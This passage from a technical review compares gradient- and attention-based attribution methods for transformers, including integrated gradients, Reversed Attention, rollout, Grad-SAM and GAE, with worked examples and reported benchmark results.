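For any reasonably smooth F, the scores add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the output with the layer's actual attention and the output with that attention set to zero. This property is called completeness, and it can be used to check the approximation. Twenty steps on the squared example give a total of 1.27, about 5% too high, because the sum takes the gradient at the upper end of each step. Taking it at the midpoints would give the exact answer in this case.

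Integrated gradients scores can differ from the effects of ablation even though they satisfy completeness. In the squared example, zeroing token 1 alone lowers the prediction from 1.21 to 0.16, a fall of 1.05, but its integrated score is 0.77. The falls from zeroing each token separately are 1.05, 0.96 and −0.48, which add up to 1.53 rather than 1.21 because each token's effect depends on the others. Integrated gradients divides these interactions among the tokens so that the scores add up to 1.21.

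The zero-attention baseline also needs care. At this baseline, no token in the layer attends to any token, including itself. The layer's heads output nothing, but the residual stream still carries everything from earlier layers forward, and the other layers still use attention. A model may well make the same prediction with one layer's attention switched off, in which case that layer's scores must add up to almost zero, although some of them may be large and cancel out. The totals for different layers also do not add up to the whole prediction, because each layer has its own baseline.

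Softmax could not produce the intermediate weights on this path, because its rows always sum to 1 and the rows halfway along the path sum to 0.5. The path reduces all the weights together, so no token gains weight when another loses it. The scores are therefore closer to the effects of zeroing than to those of masking.

A different path would satisfy completeness just as well. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and actual values of 1 and 3. The straight path gives x₁ all the credit, while averaging over the two paths that change one input at a time gives each input half. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective", but they prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*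 (2025) replaces the straight line with a different path. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give stronger sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients. These theorems address how to divide a difference among the inputs after a baseline has been chosen, and they don't help with choosing the baseline.

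### What integrated attention scores can pick out

Hao and colleagues tested their scores on BERT after fine-tuning it for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took the largest score in each head, averaged it over examples, and removed heads in order of this average. Removing the heads with the highest scores reduced accuracy much more than removing those with the largest attention weights, and many low-scoring heads could be removed with little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the scores find heads the model depends on, but weaker evidence about single attention weights, because each removal deletes a head's entire attention matrix.

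They also joined the strongest connections in successive layers into a tree that shows how words combine on their way to the prediction. In another experiment, they took the word pairs with the strongest connections in some examples and inserted them into others as triggers, which often changed BERT's predictions. So the method can find influential words, but adding a word changes keys, values and attention weights throughout the model, and the experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the score of any one connection was right.

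Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, used the same integral, also with a zero baseline and 20 steps. They asked whether BERT answers questions by connecting the answer to a related concept in the question, such as "bird" for an answer about where birds live, and they compared the integrated scores with plain attention weights. They say the method simulates pruning one attention head, but their formula scales down every head in the layer at once. A head's score can therefore differ from the effect of pruning it alone, just as 0.77 differed from 1.05 for token 1.

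### The backward pass as an attention matrix

The gradient at the attention scores forms a table with a row and a column for each token, just like attention itself. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, propose to read it as an attention map. For a head with d entries per key, each entry of their matrix is

R_ij = A_ij (u_j − ū_i) / √d

where the u_j now come from the gradient of a loss. Apart from the constant √d, this is the score gradient derived above.

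R partly resembles the attention matrix. In a model that reads left to right, both matrices are zero for later tokens. The forward pass multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and the backward pass multiplies R by the keys to get the gradient for the queries, and by the queries to get the gradient for the keys. Unlike attention weights, the entries of R can be negative, and each row sums to 0, so R describes a transfer of attention between tokens.

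The map depends on which target word the researcher chooses for the loss. Katz and Wolf gave GPT2-small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of". In one late head, ordinary attention went mostly to the first token. With "tomato" as the target, Reversed Attention was strongest for attention from "of" to "tomato", and with "cherry" as the target, the emphasis moved to "Cherry". They point out that Reversed Attention shows how training would change the head, which may differ from what the head does now.

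The signs are easy to misread. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative entry marks a link that training would strengthen. The paper explains this correctly in one passage and reverses it in another.

Katz and Wolf tested the maps by switching off every head, then switching the heads back on in order of the size of their Reversed Attention maps and recording accuracy. A ranking scores well if accuracy recovers after only a few heads. They compared this ranking with one from causal mediation, which replaces each head's output in turn and measures the effect on the prediction. On GPT2-xl, with five worked examples in the prompt, Reversed Attention scored higher on all six tasks shown in the main text, including 0.32 against 0.27 for antonyms and 0.44 against 0.34 for naming an athlete's sport. With only one worked example, causal mediation scored higher on four of the six. Reversed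 Attention takes one forward and one backward pass per example, while causal mediation takes a forward pass for each of GPT2-xl's 1,200 heads.

Ranking heads by the size of their ordinary attention maps did worse than a random order on all six tasks with five examples. This is partly explained by how size is measured. A row of attention weights is longest as a vector when all the weight falls on one token, so the ranking favours heads that attend almost entirely to a sink. Gradient times attention would have been a more informative comparison. Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient methods might do as well or better, and say they were not trying to find the best way to locate important heads.

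Their other test, attention patching, uses the maps to change the model's behavior without changing its parameters. They computed Reversed Attention for a set of training examples with known answers, averaged it for each head, and added a scaled copy of the average to the attention weights on new examples. The table gives the accuracy of GPT2-xl before and after patching.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Unpatched | Averaged attention added | Reversed Attention added |
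|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| | 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| | 5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Capitalising a word | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Choosing the middle of three words | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | 1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Next item in a series | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| | 1 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Some of these gains are very large, and they show that the gradient points to changes in attention that also help on new examples. But the comparison with averaged attention makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Adding a map whose rows sum to 0 redistributes attention without changing the total, while adding ordinary attention also makes the head's output larger, unless one rescales it.

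All the examples in a task had to have the same length and format, so a patch can work just by making a head attend to a particular position. That would be enough for choosing the middle of three words. The test also measures improvement in predictions, many of which were wrong to begin with, so a map can show what a head should attend to without explaining why the model gave its original answer.

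### Lengths and directions instead of gradients

Two measures improve on attention weights without any backward pass. Kobayashi and colleagues, who found the short value vectors at BERT's separator tokens, score each token by the length of what it adds to the output, ‖A_ij ṽ_j‖, where ṽ_j is the value vector after the head's output matrix. Contribution weights, the measure of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, also take direction into account:

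c_ij = A_ij (o_i · ṽ_j) / ‖o_i‖²

where o_i is the output of the head or, in the version they tested, of the whole attention layer. The contribution weights add up to 1, over the tokens for one head or over tokens and heads together for a layer. A negative value means that the token pulls against the output.

Replacing g with o_i/‖o_i‖² in the formula for gradient times attention gives the formula for a contribution weight. A contribution weight therefore measures how much a token supports whatever the attention layer outputs, while gradient times attention measures how much it supports one particular prediction.

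The head from the start of this report illustrates the difference. Its value vectors are (0.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose its output matrix is the identity and the prediction depends only on the second entry of the head's output, so that g = (0, 1).

| Token | Attention weight | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight | Gradient times attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0 |
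| 2 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

All three measures correct the ranking given by the attention weights by putting token 2 first. They disagree about token 3, which has a negligible contribution weight but cancels more than a third of token 2's effect on this prediction. Most of the head's output lies in a direction that does not affect the prediction, and only the gradient reflects that.

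The measures without gradients are suited to studying the head's output itself. Kobayashi and colleagues used them in a German-to-English translation model to find which source word corresponds to each translated word. At the best layer, vector lengths had an alignment error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for attention weights and 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Vector lengths also did better than an earlier gradient method. The layer with the longest weighted vectors was also the most accurate, so it could be found from the lengths without human alignments. But choosing the layer this way worked only for matching source words to the word the model had just read. For the word it was about to produce, the same rule picked a layer with an error rate of 83%, twice that of the best layer.

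They also observe that the gradient of a head's output with respect to its input, like the attention weight, ignores the length of the input vector. If an output is a sum of terms k × a, its derivative with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. The gradient with respect to a token's vector therefore contains the attention weight but not the vector's length, while the gradient with respect to the attention weight contains the vector but not the weight. Multiplying either gradient by the missing factor fixes the problem.

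Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the models predicted text, then did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. Contribution weights performed better than attention weights and vector lengths at every removal rate. Adding vector direction to the score helped more than adding vector length.

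The comparison left out attention sinks, which probably favored contribution weights in the test that removes high-scoring tokens. Contribution weights rank sinks low, while attention weights rank them near the top, and shrinking a sink's value vector harms the model's predictions. None of the other measures used gradients, so the experiment does not show whether the layer's own output is a good enough substitute for g.

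### Gradients in a one-layer model

If a model is small enough, we can write out a gradient exactly and compare it with the attention weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does this for a classifier with a single attention layer. A special classification token supplies the query, and a linear readout W turns each head's output into a number. The prediction is the average of these numbers, and the model classifies a review as positive or negative according to its sign.

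For one head, they show that the gradient with respect to the vector e_t of an input token is

A_t W_vᵀWᵀ + (A_t/√d) W(v_t − Σ_s A_s v_s) W_kᵀq

where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, and q is the query. The readout is linear, so u_t is simply W v_t, and both derivatives from the start of this section turn up here. The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes at a fixed attention weight. In the other term, A_t W(v_t − Σ_s A_s v_s) is the score gradient A_t(u_t − ū), and the rest describes how the token's vector affects its score.

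Attention weights leave out two parts of this formula, the sign of a token's effect and the readout. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the prediction. In one of the paper's examples, every method marks "questionable" as important, but only gradient times input and LIME, a method based on removing words, show that it makes the review more negative. The average and maximum attention weights both rank "popular" highest, which no other method does. The readout matters because if W v_t = 0, the token adds nothing to the prediction, however much attention it gets.

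Such a token can still affect the prediction. Its gradient times attention is zero, but its score gradient is −A_t ū because it takes attention away from tokens that do matter. Masking it would return that attention to them.

The analysis also connects gradients with removal. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder token, records the predictions, and fits a linear model to them. For long documents, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score is approximately

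(3/2) (A_t W v_t − A'_t W v'_t)

where the primes mark the attention weight and value vector that the placeholder would have in the same position. The first product is gradient times attention. In this model, a method that never computes a gradient arrives at almost the same quantity, less what the placeholder would have contributed.

The rescaling effect from the three-token example does not appear in this result because the theorem assumes that documents are much shorter than the model's maximum length and that the remaining positions are filled with padding that also receives attention. When the padding receives nearly all the attention, replacing one word barely changes the softmax denominator, so the other weights stay about the same. Many practical models mask the padding. In those models, each word's attention weight depends more on the other words, and the effect of masking a word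 could again have a different sign from its gradient times attention.

A single layer with a linear readout is also the most favourable setting for gradients, because g is the same for every input. In a deeper model, g depends on the input and on the attention weights. Lopardo and colleagues warn that in deeper models approximation errors may accumulate from layer to layer, and the link they find between gradients and attention weights may not hold.

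## Combining attention gradients across heads and layers

An image classifier with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer produces 144 attention matrices for each image, and every attention weight in them has its own gradient. To explain a prediction, researchers need a much smaller summary, such as one score per image patch or word. They combine the layers by either adding or multiplying them, and the choice matters.

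### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the layers and uses no gradients. If W is a layer's attention matrix averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, rollout computes

Â = ½W + ½I

for each layer and then multiplies the results, with the last layer on the left:

rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

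The identity matrix represents the residual stream, through which each token keeps its own vector. The matrix product adds up the weights of all routes from an input token to a token in the final layer, where the weight of a route is the product of the weights along it. Each row still sums to 1, so its entries look like shares. For a classifier, the relevant row is the classification token's, because the classifier uses only that token's final vector.

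Rollout attributes half of a token's information to the residual stream in every layer, regardless of the vectors' sizes. Over 12 layers, the path that stays in the residual stream throughout receives 0.02% of the total. Rollout also weights all heads equally and ignores the value vectors and feed-forward networks. Because it doesn't use the prediction, it gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

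Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the classification token's attention in the last layer. Plain attention in the first layer scored 0.69, so most of the gain over the last layer was available without multiplying attention matrices. On a sentiment model, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, against 0.09 for last-layer attention. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of the many simplifying assumptions, and warn that in models that read left to right, rollout will favour early tokens because more of the other tokens can see them.

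### Adding up the layers

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, bring in the gradient and replace the product with a sum. With L layers, H heads and N tokens, the score of token j is

score_j = (1/LHN) Σ_layers Σ_heads Σ_i A_ij max(u_ij, 0)

where u_ij is the derivative of the prediction with respect to A_ij. This is gradient times attention with the negative values set to zero, averaged over every head, layer and receiving token.

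Setting negative gradients to zero loses information about what counts against a prediction. It can also make a link between two tokens appear to support a prediction when it has no net effect. If the link raises the prediction by 0.3 in one head and lowers it by 0.3 in another, the net effect is zero, but Grad-SAM's average over the two heads is 0.15. Barkan and colleagues defend the choice because they found that BERT has a great many near-zero attention weights with negative gradients, which can together cancel the few large positive values.

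Their experiments support their view. They let BERT see only the highest-scoring tokens of each text (30% for IMDB film reviews, 20% for AG News articles) and measured how well it still classified the texts. The table gives F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Score for each attention weight | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Gradient times attention, signs kept | 0.743 | 0.778 |
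| Positive gradients alone | 0.946 | 0.911 |
| Positive gradients times attention (Grad-SAM) | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| No tokens hidden | 0.957 | 0.942 |

Dropping negative gradients makes a large difference, while multiplying by the attention weight afterwards adds very little. Grad-SAM had an advantage on AG News because it used the label, taking the gradient for the correct class. Barkan and colleagues also ran the reverse test, hiding the top 20% of tokens, and the classification token's attention beat Grad-SAM on AG News, at 0.177 against 0.14.

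*LeGrad* (2024), a method for vision transformers, omits the attention weight and combines the positive part of the gradient across layers to form the explanation. Going by the table above, omitting the weight may do little harm in practice, but the score then measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so a link with almost no attention can still rank high.

Summing over layers also treats each position as if it still represented only its original token. By layer 10, the vector at the position of "not" contains information from much of the sentence, and summing attributes all of it to "not". Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices to trace this mixing back to the input.

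### Multiplying gradient-weighted layers

Two methods from 2021 put gradients into rollout. For the earlier one, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replace each layer's attention matrix with

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

and multiply the layers as before. Here ∇A holds the derivatives of the chosen class's output, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. R comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a score of 1 at the chosen class and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. LRP does go through the feed-forward networks, but it needs special code for every type of layer.

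Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then replaced R with the attention matrix itself:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer updates it to R + ĀR, so the final R is the product of the layers' I + Ā matrices. The method, which later papers call GAE or TransMM, needs only the attention weights and one backward pass.

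The ImageNet test removed parts of each image in order of their scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The table also includes a version of the LRP method that uses only the last layer.

| Method | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| LRP method, last layer only | 52.4 | 18.0 |
| LRP method, all layers | 54.2 | 17.0 |
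| GAE | 54.6 | 17.3 |

Leaving out LRP therefore barely worsened the results. The product over layers also added little, since the last layer alone came within two points. On a separate test of how well the maps overlap with the object's outline, the LRP method scored 62.0% with all layers and 59.9% with only the last layer, while rollout scored 55.4%. This is closer to a test of plausibility, because a model may recognise a dog from its head alone.

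In both methods, the gradient passes through the feed-forward networks, so it reflects their effect on the prediction at that point. But the step that combines the layers uses only attention and the identity matrix. If a feed-forward network erased what a patch passed on in one layer, the product would still carry that patch's score into later layers.

*GMAR* (2025) uses the gradient only to weight the heads in rollout. It computes one gradient score per head for the chosen class and normalises the scores with an L1 or L2 norm. In outline, the weighted sum Σ_h w_h A_h replaces the plain average over heads. The map then depends on the class, and the method no longer assumes that all heads matter equally. But every attention weight in a head gets the same multiplier, so GMAR cannot separate the links that support the class from those that count against it.

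### A small example with negative contributions

Suppose a two-layer model processes an image with two patches. The table gives gradient times attention for each link, already combined over heads. In layer 2, only the classification token's links can affect the prediction, because the classifier uses only that token's vector.

| Receiving token | Layer 1: from classification token, patch 1, patch 2 | Layer 2: from classification token, patch 1, patch 2 |
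|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, −0.5, 0.1 |
| Patch 1 | 0, 0, −0.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Patch 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Calling the two matrices W₁ and W₂, the combined map is the top row of

(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁

If the signs are kept, the only non-zero entry in the top row of W₂W₁ is −0.5 × −0.4 = 0.2, for the route from patch 2 through patch 1. The scores are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for patch 1 and 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 for patch 2. GAE sets the negatives to zero first, which removes the product term and gives 0.2 for patch 1 and 0.4 for patch 2, so patch 1 now counts for the prediction instead of against it.

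Neither map is right. If the model is linear, the −0.4 is the amount by which patch 2 lowers the output through patch 1, and it is already part of the −0.5 in layer 2. In total, patch 2 contributes 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, and patch 1 contributes 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Dropping the negative values hides the route by which patch 2 lowers the output. Keeping them is arguably worse for patch 2, because multiplying two negatives makes that route count as a positive contribution.

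### Why GAE works anyway

The product is wrong here because each entry is already a contribution to the final output. The gradient at a link in layer 1 includes the effect of everything that happens in layer 2, so multiplying by layer 2's contributions counts them twice. Multiplying makes sense in rollout, where the entries are only mixing proportions.

This is the main objection in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, a critique from September 2026 by Cui and Fan. In the earlier example of a model that predicts a length in metres, the product of W₁ and W₂ is in square metres, but GAE adds it to W₁ and W₂, which are in metres. The ranking of patches can therefore depend on the unit. Suppose one patch has a first-order score of 0.3, and another has 0.2 plus 0.02 from a product of two layers. The first patch ranks higher in metres, at 0.3 to 0.22, but lower in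 centimetres, at 30 to 220.

Cui and Fan argue that GAE succeeds because the products are usually too small to matter. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the average entry of Ā in a standard vision transformer was about 0.00002. When they left out all the products and only added up the layers, the results of a patch-removal test were nearly identical. In practice, GAE sums the classification token's positive gradient-times-attention values over the layers. Grad-SAM does almost the same thing, but also counts attention from other tokens. GAE therefore largely loses the indirect routes that rollout was designed to trace.

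A rough calculation is consistent with this. With 12 layers, 197 tokens and evenly spread values, entries of this average size would make the products of two layers about 2% as large as the first-order terms. The products are this small partly because GAE averages over heads. The heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, so summing would be a more natural way to measure contributions, and with 12 heads it would raise the figure to about 28%. The unweighted identity matrix also matters, because it makes the residual path very strong relative to entries of 0.00002.

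Cui and Fan built a three-layer linear model and multiplied its inputs by 10,000 to show that the product terms can far exceed the first-order score. One patch then had a first-order score of about 470 and product terms of 4.8 million. A real transformer normalises its vectors between layers, so inputs that large would not have the same effect, but the product terms might still dominate in a model with very large outputs.

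The critique fits less well where one kind of token attends to another, such as text to image patches. At that step, Chefer and colleagues rescale the accumulated self-attention scores so that each row sums to 1. The rescaled entries have no units and are not tiny, so their products with Ā can matter. Cui and Fan checked two models of this kind, LXMERT and DETR, and found that nearly all entries of Ā were small, but they did not examine the rescaled matrices. The method's advantage over the LRP version was also much larger in DETR, an object detector. When the maps were used as object outlines, the method had an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for the LRP version.

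As a replacement, Cui and Fan propose Cumulative Asset Holdings, which computes integrated gradients for each patch position's input vector at every layer, then sums them across layers. The units are consistent, but the sum again credits positions whose vectors already hold information from other patches. Because they consider the usual tests flawed, they evaluate the method only by the numerical error of the integrated gradients. There is therefore no evidence yet that its maps are more faithful than GAE's. They also argue that integrated gradients cannot be applied to attention weights, since these come from the same features as the value vectors. That seems too strong, because Hao and colleagues applied them by scaling the attention weights in one layer while keeping its value vectors fixed.

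### Steering the gradient with a second class

In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (May 2026), Cui, Fan and Chen propose keeping the negative values. They compare GAE with a version that uses the full signed gradient and one that uses its absolute value. The absolute version highlights every object the model has learned to recognise, whichever class is being explained. The signed version works well on images with two objects, where it marks one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it, but it fails to cover the object properly when there is only one. They suggest that the other 999 classes then affect the gradient in a mixture of directions that is hard to interpret.

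Their solution is to choose the competing class. Instead of the logit of one class, they differentiate

(logit₁ − logit₂) / logit₁

so that the map shows which parts of the image favour class 1 over class 2. In one case, the model classified a picture as a bald eagle although its label was "kite". The map showed the white head, the eagle's most distinctive feature, as evidence for "kite". Cui, Fan and Chen then looked through the training data and found many bald eagles mislabelled as kites. It is a single case, but a good example of an attribution leading to something one can check.

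The numerical test is less convincing. They attached a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet images and removed patches in order of their scores. With the highest scores removed first, the signed version and GAE did about equally well. With the lowest removed first, the signed version was clearly better, because it removed the zebra first, which raised accuracy. That confirms that it can identify a competing object, but most photographs don't have an unrelated picture attached. The signed version also multiplies the layers, so the September critique still applies, including the problem that two negative values multiply to a positive one.

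### From attention weights to sparse features

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a master's thesis, keeps TransMM but corrects its map with information from the residual stream. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to fur or to printed text. If x_t is the vector at patch t, D is the dictionary and f_t lists how active each feature is, then x_t ≈ D f_t. With g_t as the gradient of the class's logit with respect to x_t, the patch's score is

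s_t = Σ_k f_t,k (Dᵀg_t)_k

Šula applies TransMM's rule to features by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient with respect to that feature. Šula then rescales the scores around their median and turns each into a gate, a multiplier between 1/c and c for some maximum c. In a few chosen layers, each gate multiplies the attention that its patch receives in Ā.

Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet. SaCo removes groups of patches separately and checks whether higher-scoring groups have larger effects. Faithfulness correlation compares the total score of random sets of patches with the change in the logit when those patches are replaced. Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring patches first, and a lower score is better.

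| Dataset | Measure | TransMM | With gates | With shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| | Faithfulness correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| | Pixel flipping | 93.17 | 83.06 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| | Faithfulness correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| | Pixel flipping | 94.50 | 92.82 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
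| | Faithfulness correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |
| | Pixel flipping | 8.83 | 8.52 | 9.70 |

The gates improved all nine results, by 10% to 35% on SaCo and 10% to 43% on faithfulness correlation. The gains on pixel flipping were smaller, and the gain on endoscopy images was not statistically significant. Šula chose the layers and gate settings separately for each dataset, using validation images and the same three measures. TransMM has no such settings to tune.

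Šula concludes that the meaning of the features is essential, because shuffling the dictionary removed most or all of the gain. The algebra suggests otherwise. Summing over all the features gives

s_t = g_t · D f_t ≈ g_t · x_t

which is ordinary gradient times input for the patch's vector, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error and bias term. The division into features cancels out. Shuffling the dictionary means that D f_t no longer resembles x_t, so it would ruin the score even if the features had no meaning at all. The missing comparison is a gate computed directly from g_t · x_t. If it did as well, one could get the same improvement without training an autoencoder.

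The features could still help explain why a gate changed a patch's score. On ImageNet, Šula found one that responds to watermarks and lowers the scores of patches with printed text. Another responds to fur, and in a picture of a giant panda it wrongly lowered the score of the panda's coat.

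## Testing whether the scores predict the effect of changing attention

The gradient at an attention weight predicts roughly how much the output should change, and in which direction, when the weight changes. The most direct way to test this prediction is to change the weight and run the model again. Most researchers instead change the input or the model's parameters, and those results need more careful interpretation.

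### Removing attention weights from text classifiers

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They then set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

These classifiers were not transformers. Each had one attention head in its final attention layer, followed by only a linear layer and a softmax, so no later attention layer could make up for a removed weight. The head attended to words in half of the designs and to sentences in the other half. Beneath it was a recurrent encoder (which mixes information across the whole text), a convolutional encoder (which mixes it only between close neighbours), or no encoder. The six designs and four datasets gave 24 models.

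Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the largest weight in each document with the effect of removing a random one. Removing the largest weight nearly always had more effect, but often only slightly more, even when that weight was 0.4 larger than the random one. In the sentence-level models with a recurrent encoder, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents.

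They then removed attention weights one at a time until the predicted class changed; a better ranking needs fewer removals. They compared a random order with rankings by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of the two. In all 16 models with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of those models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of all documents. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. In models without an encoder, attention weights did at least as well as gradients, though the product still often needed the fewest removals.

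The gradient alone was worse at finding the single most important item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing its top-ranked item changed the class less often than removing the item with the largest attention weight. Removing the item ranked highest by the product of gradient and weight changed the class more often than removing the largest-weight item in all 24. This is expected because an item can have a large gradient but a weight near zero, so removing it takes away almost no attention.

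Rescaling the remaining weights may have put both gradient rankings at a disadvantage, because the effect of removal with rescaling follows the gradient at the attention score, as the three-token example showed. Serrano and Smith did not test that gradient.

A ranking that does well on this test finds the vectors the classifier uses, but those vectors may not correspond to the original words. In the word-level models with a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the weights before the predicted class changed. They suspect that the encoder had spread the evidence across many positions, because models with little or no mixing needed far fewer removals. Transformers mix tokens in every layer, so the same caution applies to them. Serrano and Smith also note that multi-head attention and self-attention could behave differently.

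### Forcing heads to attend in translation models

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) raised attention weights, instead of removing them, in transformer language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The main task was choosing the right pronoun. The English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The model assigns probabilities to several translations that differ in one word, and it is correct if the right translation gets the highest probability.

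To intervene, they pick a head and a relation, such as the link from the pronoun to the noun it stands for, and force the head to put a share C of its attention there. If Y is the set of target tokens, each target's attention score becomes

s_ij = log[ C / (|Y|(1 − C)) × Σ_k exp(s_ik) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens outside Y. If those exponentials add up to 10, a single target needs a score of log(99 × 10), or about 6.9, to receive 99% of the attention. The other tokens keep their scores and share the remaining 1%. The outcome is the change in accuracy over the whole dataset.

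Trying every head and relation in the 9-billion-parameter model would take 5,824 GPU-hours on the pronoun test alone. Maka and colleagues therefore use gradients to choose the most promising 3%, which cuts the total to 175. They backpropagate a loss to the attention weights, take the steepest downhill slope among the token pairs in the relation, and average it over all examples. (They call the weights "attention scores", but they differentiate after the softmax.) Their preferred loss is

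max(0, μ − P(right word) + P(most likely wrong word))

They set the margin μ to 0, so only examples the model gets wrong contribute to the gradient.

The table compares this loss with the standard one, the negative log-probability of the right word. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the head-relation pairs that clearly raised accuracy at the top, and a perfect score is 1. The correlations (Pearson's r) compare the preferred loss's gradients with the changes in accuracy.

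| Model and test | Average precision, standard loss | Average precision, preferred loss | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, pairs that raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.005 | 0.536 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.001 | 0.561 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.584 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.012 | 0.680 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
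| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.451 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The results depend heavily on the choice of loss. The standard loss almost always fails, probably because attention that makes every pronoun more likely also lowers this loss. The other losses that compared right and wrong answers scored between 0.26 and 0.66, so comparing the answers matters much more than the exact formula.

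The high correlations in the last column overstate how useful the gradients are in practice, because nobody knows in advance which pairs will raise accuracy. Over all pairs, the correlation is weak to moderate. Maka and colleagues explain that forcing attention onto one token takes it away from others, which may be why accuracy falls. The derivative with respect to a single attention weight leaves out this reduction in attention to other tokens, whereas the derivative with respect to the attention score would include it. Even so, the gradients are much more informative than the average attention weight, whose correlation with the change in accuracy was between about −0.10 and 0.05.

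The most important result for attribution comes from a smaller experiment, in which Maka and colleagues varied the forced attention of three heads from 1% to 99% and recomputed the gradients at each step. The gradient accumulated over the dataset changed steadily in one direction, but in a sample of 30 examples the gradients rose and fell, and some changed sign. The gradient at the original attention weight can therefore have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a large change in a single example, although averaging over thousands of examples reduces this problem. Maka and colleagues compare this averaging with integrated gradients, but integrated gradients averages along a path for one input, which is what an explanation of one prediction would need. Their results support using gradients to find heads that matter across a dataset, but give little reason to trust the score of one attention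 weight in one prediction.

They also tested the method on a simpler task. The model reads that two people went somewhere and that one of them "gave a drink to", and it must supply the other's name. EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9% of the time, so the preferred loss would have had almost no errors to use. With a loss based on the difference in log-probability between the two names, the gradients correlated at 0.67 with the effects of forcing attention. The outcome was also a difference in logits, which reflects small effects that a count of correct answers would miss.

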